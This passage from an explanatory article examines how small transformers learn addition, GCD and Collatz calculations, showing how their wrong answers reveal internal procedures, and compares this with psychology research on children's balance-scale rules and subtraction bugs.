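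The last two columns of the table also show that a profile can mislead when read as a scale of difficulty. The damaged networks got these digits right in every sum with two carries but made many errors on sums with none. The ablation suggests that the networks could still add and carry but could no longer determine when to carry, although these scores alone might suggest that they could carry but not add.

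In one network, Kruthoff removed about 86 of the 128 neurons in the final MLP, choosing those that were more active on sums with carries than on sums without. Every digit that needed a carry then came out one too low, while all the other digits were still correct. This separated the two cases more cleanly than removing the whole MLP, which also caused some errors in sums without carries.

He then examined how the networks represented different sums. After the first layer, the networks grouped sums by whether the digits in a column added up to 10 or more, with a total of 9 forming a separate group. After the attention heads of the second layer, they grouped sums by whether the column would receive a carry. The first layer therefore mostly adds digits, and the second determines where a carry belongs and adds it. One-layer networks did not reach perfect accuracy, and they never grouped sums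 by whether a column would receive a carry.

Networks with the same perfect accuracy can differ somewhat in how they handle carries. Networks that Kruthoff trained on fewer examples still reached perfect accuracy, but one moved carry information in the first layer instead of the second. In most networks with a larger MLP block, removing the whole block lowered accuracy in every category, and he had to single out about 650 neurons to affect carrying alone.

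A two-column lookahead is enough to solve three-digit sums, so success on them does not show that a network has learned a carrying procedure that works for long chains. Kruthoff sorted four-digit sums into thirteen categories and found the same division of labour in a network trained on them. The carrying that networks learned from three-digit sums did not automatically extend to new positions. These networks got only 10–15% of six-digit sums right, even in a format with room for the extra digits. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought their accuracy on six digits close to perfect.

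### Training on rare sums and adding a second layer

Long carry chains are so rare that a network might never learn to handle them from random sums. If the digits were random, a training run of 30,000 batches of 64 questions would contain 1.92 million questions, but only about 86 would have a carry that starts in the units and passes through four digit pairs that sum to nine. For ten-digit numbers, a run of 40,000 batches would have about a 0.1% chance of including a carry that passes through nine such pairs.

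Quirke and colleagues therefore added extra sums with long carry chains, such as 44445 + 55555 = 100000 and 1234 + 8769 = 10003, to their training data. They studied 44 networks trained on addition, subtraction or both, for numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most of the addition networks got more than 99.999% of questions right.

Enriching the training data with long chains made the one-layer networks train faster but did not reduce their loss. Increasing the number of heads from three to four or five did not help either, nor did letting the network process a few extra tokens before writing the first digit. The smallest design that greatly reduced the loss had two layers with three heads each.

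This comparison explains the failing category better than the scores alone. Lack of practice is probably not the cause, since training on more long carry chains did not help. A shortage of heads is also unlikely, because extra heads in the same layer made little difference. A second layer lets the network combine results the first layer has already calculated, which is useful when a carry has to pass through several columns.

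The successful networks learned from a mixture of sums artificially enriched with long carry chains. Quirke and colleagues say their algorithm "naturally arises" when transformers learn addition in their setup, but that setup includes this enrichment. Their results show what two-layer networks can learn when they see enough long chains, but not what they would learn from ordinary sums.

### A carry with three possible values

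Quirke and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to a calculation that marks each column's carry as 0, 1 or uncertain. Kill columns get 0, generate columns get 1, and propagate columns stay uncertain until the carry from the column to the right is known.

For example, consider 555 + 448:

1. The hundreds digits, 5 and 4, sum to 9, so their carry is uncertain.
2. The tens digits, also 5 and 4, sum to 9, so their carry is uncertain too.
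3. The units digits, 5 and 8, sum to 13, so their carry is 1.
4. The tens take the value from the units, so their carry becomes 1.
5. The hundreds take the value from the tens, so their carry also becomes 1.

The first digit of the answer is therefore 1. The hundreds and tens each total 9 + 1 = 10 and leave a 0, and the units leave a 3, so the answer is 1003. In 555 + 443, the units sum to 8 and carry 0. The same steps then turn both uncertain values into 0, so there is no overflow and the answer is 998.

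The uncertain value is useful because the network processes the question from left to right, so it receives the hundreds and tens digits of the second number before the units digit. The uncertain value lets it classify each column as soon as both digits are available and resolve the uncertain ones later. With only two values, it would have to classify some columns before it had enough digits to determine whether they carry.

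The network can also combine the values in a different order. To combine two neighbouring values, it keeps the left one unless that is uncertain, and then it takes the right one. In the example, it could first combine the hundreds with the tens, which gives "uncertain", and then combine that result with the units, which gives 1. The result is always the first definite value, reading right from the column itself. If every value is uncertain, there is no carry, because nothing enters the units column.

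The one-layer network used a shortened form of this rule. It still treated a sum of 9 as a special case, but it stopped after two columns and defaulted to no carry if it had not found a definite value.

### What near-perfect scores exclude

A standard of fewer than 10 errors per million is a thousand times stricter than AdderBoard's pass mark, so it also excludes rules with longer lookahead. The table shows how many errors a rule that defaults to no carry would make on a million random sums.

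| Columns inspected | Errors on five-digit sums | Errors on six-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,500 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 45 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 |

A network that makes fewer than 10 errors per million on random five-digit sums cannot be using a lookahead that stops before the units column. But on ten-digit sums, a network with a six-column lookahead would meet the same standard, with only about 1.8 errors per million. Quirke and colleagues also tested hand-made questions that covered the rare cases, which gives better evidence about long carry chains than a million random questions would.

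Quirke and colleagues describe their categories S0 to S5 as ordered by the number of digits through which a carry has to cascade, and give 11111 + 88889 = 100000 as an example of S5. But the listed frequencies, from about 5% for S0 to about 2% for S5, match a count of the columns that generate a carry by themselves. All five columns do so in 0.45⁵, or 1.8%, of random sums, whereas a carry from the units passes through four columns that sum to nine in only 0.0045%. Under the definition that fits the frequencies, S5 would include sums like 55555 + 55555, which a one-column lookahead can solve. A perfect score on S5 would therefore be evidence that a network can cascade carries only if the categories follow the described definition.

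Even perfect scores on properly defined chains would leave the implementation open. Quirke and colleagues considered two other algorithms before they arrived at the three-valued carry, and both would get every sum in every category right:

- In one, the network uses separate yes-or-no signals for "sums to 10 or more" and "sums to 9", and checks every possible chain that could lead to a carry. They rejected it because the network did not seem to have enough active parts before the first answer digit to carry out all the checks.
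- In the other, the network stores the sum of each pair of digits as a number from 0 to 18 and works out the entire answer before it writes anything. They rejected it because experiments showed that the network was still adding pairs of digits while it wrote the answer.

These algorithms and the three-valued carry all add correctly, so no test of addition could have told them apart. The evidence against the other algorithms was where and when the network did its calculations.

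### Testing the three-valued account inside the networks

Quirke and colleagues divided each network into nodes, each consisting of one attention head or MLP at one token position. Their main five-digit network used 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer network. They found that the addition networks shared a basic method. The networks classify each column's carry before writing the first digit. Then, as they write each later digit, they add the corresponding pair of digits and any carry.

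Networks differ in which heads classify the columns, and some use two heads to add a pair of digits where others use one. Some calculate a yes-or-no carry for a column in addition to the three-valued one. This variation does not produce differences in accuracy between carry categories.

Quirke and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another question, to test what particular nodes did. When the network read the last digit of the question, one head worked out the carry from the units, which the network used for the hundreds digit and every digit to its left. For the tens digit, the same head worked out the carry again just before the network wrote that digit. A person designing the procedure would probably have calculated the carry once and reused it. The duplication doesn't affect the answer, so per-category accuracy can't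 reveal it.

The patching results agreed with the proposed role of every node tested. For two nodes, however, the researchers could not tell whether the output had two states or three, and the algorithm would work with either after small changes. The general structure is therefore better established than exactly how each node stores a carry.

Finding nodes that perform the expected steps also doesn't prove that those nodes are enough to produce the answers. A stricter test would ablate all the other nodes and score the remaining circuit separately for each chain length. A circuit could fail on every long chain and still get a high overall score, because a two-column lookahead gets 98.65% of random five-digit sums right.

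### Subtraction and multiplication

Quirke and colleagues had less success with subtraction, even though its columns have a similar structure. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one and does not if it is larger. If the two are equal, whether it borrows depends on the column to the right. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 borrow, 45 do not, and 10 depend on the next column, the same split as for carries. Long borrow chains are therefore as rare in random questions as long carry chains, so their rarity alone cannot explain the weaker results.

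A six-digit subtraction network made no errors in a million questions, but a ten-digit one made 6,672. A ten-digit addition network made none. One difference is that the subtraction networks had to write the sign first, so they had to determine which number was larger before writing any digits. For a negative answer, they also had to reverse the rule for borrowing.

Training on both operations gave better results. One ten-digit network made 295 subtraction errors per million, and another, which started from the parameters of an addition network, made 7. The two also differed in their number of heads and length of training, so the starting parameters may not account for the whole improvement. Many of the parts that had added digits now subtracted them as well. Quirke and colleagues had a less complete explanation of these networks than of the addition networks, because they had not fully worked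 out how these networks chose between the operations.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) points out that carries in multiplication can be much larger than one and can span several columns. A network that multiplies therefore has to keep track of more possibilities than 0, 1 and uncertain.

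## What can wrong answers show that scores cannot?

An accuracy score records only whether each answer was right. Two procedures can fail on exactly the same questions but give different wrong answers, so the errors can help distinguish mechanisms with the same accuracy in every category. For example, when Kruthoff's damaged networks left out a carry, they wrote a digit that was one too low. A network that wrote arbitrary digits in those columns would have had similarly low scores.

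Psychologists developed this way of reading errors to work out which procedures children use, because they could see a child's answers but not how the child reached them.

### Rules for a balance scale

In the balance-scale task, a child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the pivot and predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or stay level. The beam tips towards the side with the larger torque, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot.

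Siegler (1976), in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development*, sorted these problems into six types so that each rule a child might use would give its own pattern of answers. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe his four rules:

- **Rule I:** compare the number of weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II:** do the same, but compare distances if the weights are equal.
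- **Rule III:** consider both, and guess if they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV:** compare the torques.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each rule gets right. In the examples, "4 at 2" means four weights at distance 2.

| Problem type | Example (left, right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 at 2, 3 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
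| Weight | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 at 4, 3 at 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, more distant side falls | 3 at 1, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam balances | 3 at 2, 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III understands more about the scale but does worse on one type of problem. On these problems the heavier side falls, so Rule II gives the right answer for the wrong reason, while a child using Rule III guesses among three answers. Someone who read the profile as a measure of ability would think the child had regressed.

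The profile doesn't show which wrong answers a child gave. On distance problems, a child using Rule I scores 0% because they always predict that the beam will balance. A child who believed that weights pull harder when they are closer to the pivot would also score 0%, but would choose the wrong side. Siegler therefore compares each child's answers with those each rule predicts, and assigns the child to the rule that matches best.

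The method can only find rules that are on the list. Some children add the number of weights to the distance instead of multiplying. In the last example in the table, the sums are 3 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 3 = 5, so adding gives the right answer and the child appears to use Rule IV. With 6 weights at distance 1 on the left and 2 weights at distance 3 on the right, the torques are still equal, but the sums are 7 and 5. A child who adds will predict that the left side falls. Hofman and colleagues divide each type of conflict problem in two, according to whether adding solves it.

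Psychologists also disagree about whether children whose answers match a rule are following it. According to Thomas et al. (2009), critics have questioned whether the rules play any causal role in behaviour. *A Connectionist Model of a Continuous Developmental Transition in the Balance Scale Task* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes a neural network with no explicit rules. Its answers moved from the Rule I pattern to the Rule II pattern as its connection strengths gradually changed.

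Comparing problems within a type is one way to tell the two accounts apart. A child who follows a rule should find them all equally easy or hard, but earlier experiments found that children did better when the difference in torque was larger. Hofman and colleagues cite reanalyses that found this effect only for extreme differences, while Schapiro and McClelland argue that it occurs across the full range. In Hofman and colleagues' own comparison, distinct rules best explained the results of 779 children who took a paper test. For 808 children who played a timed online version, the best explanation combined rules with an effect of the size of the torque difference.

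### Bugs in subtraction

An arithmetic question has many more possible wrong answers than a balance-scale problem, which has only two. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) set out to explain why a student makes a mistake as well as identify it. They looked for bugs, small faults in a procedure that cause systematic errors.

Ben-Zeev gives the example 63 − 29 = 46, which comes from the "smaller-from-larger" bug. The student subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, whichever is on top. In the units, 9 − 3 = 6, and in the tens, 6 − 2 = 4. The correct answer is 34, because borrowing a ten gives 13 − 9 = 4 in the units and 5 − 2 = 3 in the tens.

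Other faulty procedures would fail on the same questions. A student might borrow a ten for the units but forget to reduce the tens digit, or write 0 whenever the top digit is too small.

| Procedure | 63 − 29 | 61 − 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct borrowing | 34 | 35 |
| Smaller from larger | 46 | 45 |
| Borrow without reducing the tens | 44 | 45 |
| Write 0 when the top digit is smaller | 40 | 40 |

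None of the three faulty procedures takes 1 from the column that should lend it, so they get every question with a borrow wrong and every other question right. Their accuracy in each category is therefore identical, however many questions the test contains, but a single answer to 63 − 29 distinguishes them. The choice of question still matters, because the first two procedures give the same answer to 61 − 26. Its units digits differ by 5, so 6 − 1 and 11 − 6 are equal.

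In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) explain that attributing a bug to a student means predicting both which questions the student will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accepted a bug only if it generated the student's answers to an entire test. This standard makes an accidental match unlikely and helps separate bugs from slips, which are unsystematic, unintended errors.

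An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a boy whose teacher thought he answered arithmetic questions at random. His answers included 365 + 574 = 819 and 923 + 481 = 114. Whenever a column added up to 10 or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and left out the units digit. He also set up a word problem correctly as 2975 + 1828, but answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the wrong answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

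A student who ignored carries would also have got this sum wrong, but would have written 3793. On long sums that don't overflow, both students would get those with no carry right and those with a carry wrong, so their accuracy profiles would be the same. They would need different help, because one does not carry at all and the other writes the carry in the wrong place.

Brown and his collaborators used computer programs to analyse the work of thousands of students and compile a catalogue of subtraction bugs. VanLehn writes in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that the early studies found a surprisingly large variety of bugs. Brown and VanLehn explained many of them as improvised repairs. For example, a student who needs to borrow from a 0 but doesn't know how to reduce it may invent a way to continue.

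The catalogue had limitations similar to Siegler's list of rules. Brown and VanLehn called it an "extensional, ad hoc theory" because it explained errors as combinations of bugs that researchers had already described. Orey and Burton (1992) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that programs of this kind could not diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Some of these children may have had bugs that were missing from the catalogue, and others may not have been following a stable procedure.

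### A network that finds only some common divisors

Researchers can apply the same method to neural networks, which can answer far more questions than a child. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to calculate the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The numbers ranged up to one million, and each network received them as sequences of digits.

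Charton used the correct answer as the category, so all pairs with a GCD of 15 form one category. He tested each network on two sets of 100,000 pairs. The natural test set contained random pairs, which have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²). About 61% of these pairs have a GCD of 1, 15% have a GCD of 2, and 0.27% have a GCD of 15. The stratified test set contained about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100.

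When Charton wrote the numbers in base 10, the best network got 84.7% of the natural test set right, but on the stratified test set it could find only 13 of the 100 GCDs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The overall score was high because these 13 include the most common GCDs. Even a network that always answered 1 would have scored 61% on the natural test set.

This profile shows where the network fails but doesn't reveal what it does in the other 87 categories. It might answer 1 whenever it cannot find the GCD, or give some arbitrary number. Charton examined the outputs and found that three rules accounted for nearly all of them:

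1. The network gives the same output for almost all pairs with the same GCD.
2. Its correct outputs are products of the prime numbers that divide the base, which are 2 and 5 in base 10.
3. For any other GCD, its output is the largest of its correct outputs that divides the GCD.

The numbers 300,015 and 600,045 have a GCD of 15. The largest of the 13 correct outputs that divides 15 is 5, so the rules predict an output of 5. In Charton's test, the network gave this answer for almost every pair with a GCD of 15. It therefore scored 0% in this category, even though its output depended on whether both numbers were multiples of 5. A network that answered 1 in every category it could not solve would have had the same accuracy in every category.

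The last digits of a number may explain why the network succeeds with some divisors and fails with others. In base 10, a number is a multiple of 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, and a multiple of 25 if it ends in 00, 25, 50 or 75. No such test exists for multiples of 3, since their last digit can be any digit.

If this explanation is right, writing the same numbers in another base should change the errors in a predictable way. In base 30, the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, while in base 31 it is enough only for divisibility by 31. The table shows the most frequent output in four bases, with correct outputs in bold.

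| Correct GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | **6** | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | **15** | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | **20** | **20** | 1 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **31** |

Every entry follows from the three rules. The same question can get the answer 1, 5 or 15, depending only on the base in which Charton wrote the numbers. The question's difficulty cannot explain this, because the two numbers and their GCD are the same in every base.

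The rules also predict the overall score. The frequencies of the 13 correct GCDs add up to 84.3%, close to the measured 84.7%. Charton's appendix gives a theoretical score of 88.6% for base 10, but the result of its formula for bases with more than one prime factor differs from the sum of the frequencies. The error is larger in base 15, where the formula gives 80.3% and the frequencies add up to 71.2%. The network scored 71.7%, so the discrepancy came from the formula, not the three rules.

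### When balanced training changes the answers

Charton also trained networks on the same number of pairs for each GCD. This made their outputs harder to explain and their scores a poor guide to what they had learned.

After 266 rounds of training, each with 300,000 examples, one base-10 network scored 81% on the natural test set. It answered 1 for every pair whose GCD was not divisible by 2 or 5, such as 1, 3, 7 or 9. One round later, it scored 6% and answered 11 for some of these pairs and 19 for the rest. After another round, it answered 73 for all of them and scored 4%.

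The network was still sorting the pairs into much the same groups as before and had changed only the answer it gave for each group, although the scores suggest that it had lost nearly everything it had learned. Since 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1, the overall score depended mainly on whether the network answered 1 for the group containing those pairs.

The per-category profile was misleading too, because it could suggest that the network had lost some sub-skills and gained others. The network got 14 GCDs right before the first of these changes and 14 after it, but half of them were different. The wrong answers are better evidence of what stayed the same, because GCDs that shared an output before the change still shared one afterwards.

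According to Charton, a network trained on random pairs learns to give the most common answer in each group, which is also the smallest. With balanced training, no answer in a group is more common than the others, so the network's choice becomes somewhat arbitrary. The rules then predict which pairs will get the same answer, but not what that answer will be.

In base 1000, even this weaker pattern disappeared with longer training on balanced data. After 400 rounds, the network gave 18 different answers for pairs with a GCD of 1, none more than 13% of the time. By round 740, it could find 95 of the 100 GCDs, although it was right for only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1. It got far more categories right than the base-10 network trained on random pairs, but Charton no longer had a simple set of rules that described its outputs.

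### Correct arithmetic with the wrong number of steps

The GCD task had only about a hundred common answers. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studied a calculation with millions of possible answers, so a match between a predicted error and an actual one is much less likely to be a coincidence.

The calculation comes from the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is followed by half its value and each odd number n by (3n + 1)/2. A long Collatz step begins with an odd number and has two stages:

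1. Replace n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even.
2. Halve the result until it is odd.

For example, the first stage takes 11 up to 17 and then 26, and the second stage halves 26 to 13, so the answer for 11 is 13. If the first stage has k upward steps and the second has k′ halvings, the answer for n is ((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1)/2ᵏ′. For 11, k is 2 and k′ is 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers on odd numbers up to a trillion, one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. They then grouped the numbers by their remainder after division by a power of two, such as 8 or 16, to see which ones the networks got right. Numbers with the same remainder share their last few binary digits.

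When numbers were grouped by enough of their final binary digits, every category was either more than 95% or less than 1% correct. The base-11 network scored 37% overall. It got 99.9% of numbers ending in 001 right and 96.6% of those ending in 1011, but almost none of the others. These two endings cover a quarter and an eighth of all odd numbers, or 37.5% in total.

Charton and Narayanan then proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of a number determine how many upward steps and halvings it needs. All numbers ending in 001 need one upward step and one halving, and all numbers ending in 1011 need two upward steps and one halving. The binary categories therefore correspond to different versions of the calculation.

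The networks' wrong answers fit this explanation. In base 27, about a quarter of all outputs were even, although the correct answer is always odd. Even outputs made up 88% of the errors, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the network had guessed between odd and even. Charton and Narayanan found that about three-quarters of the wrong outputs were the correct answer multiplied by 2, 4, 8 or another power of two, which is the result of halving too few times.

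The table applies their rule for the base-11 network to some small numbers. Nearly all the numbers in the actual test had 11 or 12 decimal digits.

| Binary ending | Correct calculation | Upward steps, halvings | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 9 → 14 → 7 | 1, 1 | 7 (correct) |
| 1011 | 11 → 17 → 26 → 13 | 2, 1 | 13 (correct) |
| 1101 | 13 → 20 → 10 → 5 | 1, 2 | 10 (one halving too few) |
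| 10011 | 19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11 | 2, 2 | 22 (one halving too few) |
| 00101 | 5 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 1, 3 | 4 (two halvings too few) |

Numbers that need one or two upward steps and more than one halving make up 37.5% of all odd numbers. If the rule is right, the same share of outputs should be too large by a power of two. The measured share was 37.2%. The accuracy score counts these outputs as wrong, just like the remaining 25%, for which the network also got the first stage wrong.

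Errors in the first stage are harder to recognise because the calculation may not end in a whole number. Starting from 7, the correct calculation takes three upward steps, to 11, 17 and 26, and then one halving, to 13. Stopping after two upward steps gives 17, and half of that is 8.5, so a network that can write only whole numbers has to output a nearby one. In several bases that Charton and Narayanan examined, between 80% and 95% of these errors were close to the result of taking the largest number of upward steps the network could handle and then halving once.

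They found that in more than 90% of failures, the network did the correct arithmetic but used the wrong number of steps. Networks in different bases also failed on mostly the same numbers. The base-15 and base-17 networks each scored about 82%, and both failed on the same 17% of the test numbers. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only about 3%.

### Why the errors are strong evidence

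The evidence in these two studies is stronger than in most comparisons of accuracy, partly because the networks get nearly everything right in some categories and nearly everything wrong in others. Length, noise or general difficulty would normally lower accuracy gradually, so they don't easily explain why a network gets 96.6% of numbers ending in 1011 right but fewer than 0.1% of those ending in 1101. Both endings are equally common, the numbers are equally long, and the network saw tens of millions of examples of each in training.

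The boundaries between categories also come from mathematics. Charton and Narayanan's theorem about binary endings is true whatever any network does, and the same categories account for the scores in all 56 bases. This matters because they noticed the pattern in the scores before they explained it, so they could be suspected of searching for categories that fitted. Boundaries fitted to one network's errors would be unlikely to work for the others.

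Finally, the predictions often specify the exact wrong answer. Many explanations could predict that a network will fail on a certain kind of number, but few would predict an output with a dozen digits that is exactly twice the correct answer. An off-by-one error at the end of a carry chain is much less specific, because several faults could cause it.

This method depends on having errors to examine, so it could not have separated the three addition algorithms that Quirke and colleagues considered.

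### What the errors leave unknown

Both studies compared only inputs with outputs, so they cannot separate computations that would make the same errors. For any fixed number of steps, the long Collatz step reduces to a simple formula. With one upward step and one halving, it is (3n + 1)/4, and with two upward steps and one halving, it is (9n + 5)/8. A network might carry out the steps one after another and stop too early, or it might choose from a set of such formulas and apply one directly. Both methods would turn 13 into 10, so it is safer to say the network behaves as if it used the wrong number of steps than to say it runs a loop and stops too soon.

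The GCD results also leave the networks' method uncertain. Charton suggests that networks in bases such as 10 compare the last digits with lists of possible endings, and that in practice they learn only tests that need two digits. But his base-10 network also recognised multiples of 8 and 16, and testing for these requires three and four digits. It might have used longer lists or calculated remainders some other way, and the outputs would be the same.

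It is also unclear how networks that read numbers in odd bases classify them by their last binary digits. In base 10, the last digit shows whether a number is odd or even, but in base 11 this depends on all the digits. To test whether networks could first convert the number to binary, Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks to convert between bases. Only 8 reached 98% accuracy, all for closely related bases such as 4 and 8. This makes a full conversion unlikely, although the base-11 network would have needed only the last few binary digits.

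Charton and Narayanan also trained networks to give the number of upward steps and halvings without calculating the final answer. In odd bases, these networks always answered "one and one" and never scored above 25%, even though the task looks easier than the full calculation. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training got stuck because this answer gets at least one of the two numbers right 75% of the time. Most of the odd-base networks trained on the full calculation, however, gave outputs that depended on these same two numbers, so a researcher who saw only the first experiment could wrongly conclude that such networks cannot work them out. Charton and Narayanan say that how the networks did so "remains a mystery".

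## Does the order in which categories are learned reveal separate skills?

The wrong answers in the previous section mostly came from fully trained networks, but researchers can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. A learning curve plots the accuracy or loss in a category against the amount of training. If a network gets sums without carries right early on and sums with carries right only much later, a natural interpretation is that it learned two skills, first adding digits and then carrying.

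Small arithmetic networks often learn in this staggered way. In the one-layer network that Quirke and Barez trained, the loss fell faster on sums that need no carry than on sums that do, and Charton's networks learned divisors in steps. Quirke and Barez had predicted the order in their network because some sub-tasks build on others and some are rarer in the training data. The loss curves matched their prediction but didn't show which reason explained the order.

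### Rare skills and difficult questions

A network can learn a skill late because the skill is rare in the training data, even if it doesn't depend on any other skill. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated tasks. In each, the network had to determine whether certain positions in a string of bits held an odd or even number of ones. One task appeared a tenth as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one, as if the second skill built on the first. It also learned tasks one after the other when they did build on each other.

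The rare task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, not ten times as long. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. In their simplified model of learning, with one optimiser, the common task determined nearly every adjustment until the network had learned it, and the network learned the rare task after a fixed delay. With plain gradient descent, the network improved on both tasks from the start, and the rare one took longer in proportion to its rarity. The gap between two learning curves therefore depends partly on the training algorithm.

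A single skill can also produce staggered accuracy curves if some questions require more of it than others. As a lens comes into focus, the large letters on an eye chart become legible before the small ones, although only the focus has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score rises smoothly but success is recorded only once the score passes a threshold. Two categories with different thresholds would therefore improve at different times.

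### Exact match and apparent jumps

Exact-match scoring can make smooth progress look like a skill suddenly being learned. Suppose a network's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 100% in steps of ten points, and its errors are independent. Exact-match accuracy on two-digit answers goes from 36% to 49%, 64%, 81% and 100%. On ten-digit answers, it goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 100%. The same improvement in per-digit accuracy produces both curves, even though the late rise on ten-digit answers makes it look as if they require something the network learns later.

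*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on adding four-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

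Later studies found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the correct answers in multiple-choice exams, a continuous measure, still began to improve sharply once a model's general prediction loss fell below a certain level. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that token edit distance, a smooth metric, gave similar scores to easy and hard questions in a word-unscrambling task, so its curve may be smooth because the metric is insensitive. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below its threshold despite the 70-point jump between the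 last two.

Comparing only one training run per model size can also produce a misleading jump in accuracy. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random starting points. At many model sizes, some runs mostly succeeded and others mostly failed, with few in between. The proportion of successful runs grew fairly gradually with size, but someone who trained one network of each size could see a sudden improvement. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer.

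Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in a model's mechanism. Researchers comparing categories should therefore check the order of learning with a continuous measure and repeat the training from several starting points.

### Learning addition from the highest digit down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) tracked each digit of the answer separately. They trained a six-layer transformer with 10.63 million parameters on a million sums of four random whole numbers from 0 to 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

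The network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, which is the opposite of the order used in column addition. The researchers then reversed the answers in the training data, so that the network wrote 1740 as 0471 and could work out each carry before using it. It still learned the thousands digit first, and training took longer.

The same order appeared with other random starting points, with two numbers instead of four, in networks of 20 and 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text. But when the training answers included the written total of each column, the network still learned the thousands digit first but learned the other three almost together. Networks multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the digits from both ends towards the middle. Qiu and colleagues report the reverse order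 in a one-layer network adding two five-digit numbers, where the loss fell more slowly for higher digits.

Exact-match scoring cannot explain the result in four-number addition, since the researchers scored each digit separately. Frequency cannot explain it either, because the network learned the thousands digit first even though it is the rarest, missing from the roughly 4% of sums below 1,000. But the thousands digit is easier to guess. It is 1 in about 46% of sums and 2 in another 46%, so a network that always writes 1 gets nearly half of these digits right, compared with 10% for a guess at a digit in any other position.

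The best-fitting explanation that doesn't involve separate digit skills is that the network makes a single estimate of the total, which gradually becomes more precise. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues found that the difference between the network's answer and the correct total roughly followed a normal distribution, which narrowed during training. The errors ranged over hundreds after one or two thousand training steps, but only up to about twenty after sixty thousand. The table shows how often each digit would be right if a network estimated the total with a normally distributed error and wrote down the nearest whole number.

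| Standard deviation of the error | Thousands right | Hundreds right | Tens right | Units right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 37% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 92% | 37% | 10% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 92% | 38% |

This hypothetical network has no skill specific to any digit, but its digits still become correct from the highest place down. The order alone therefore does not show that the real network learned four skills. The real network's curves did contain plateaus and sudden drops, which a steadily shrinking error would not produce, but an estimate that improved in bursts could.

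### Why the thousands digit might come first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues explain the order using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The four units digits in a question determine the units digit of the answer, but any three of them give no information about it, because the fourth could be anything. A network therefore can't begin learning the units digit from simple relationships between single digits. The thousands digit is easier to start learning, because a sum that includes a number in the 900s is more likely to be high.

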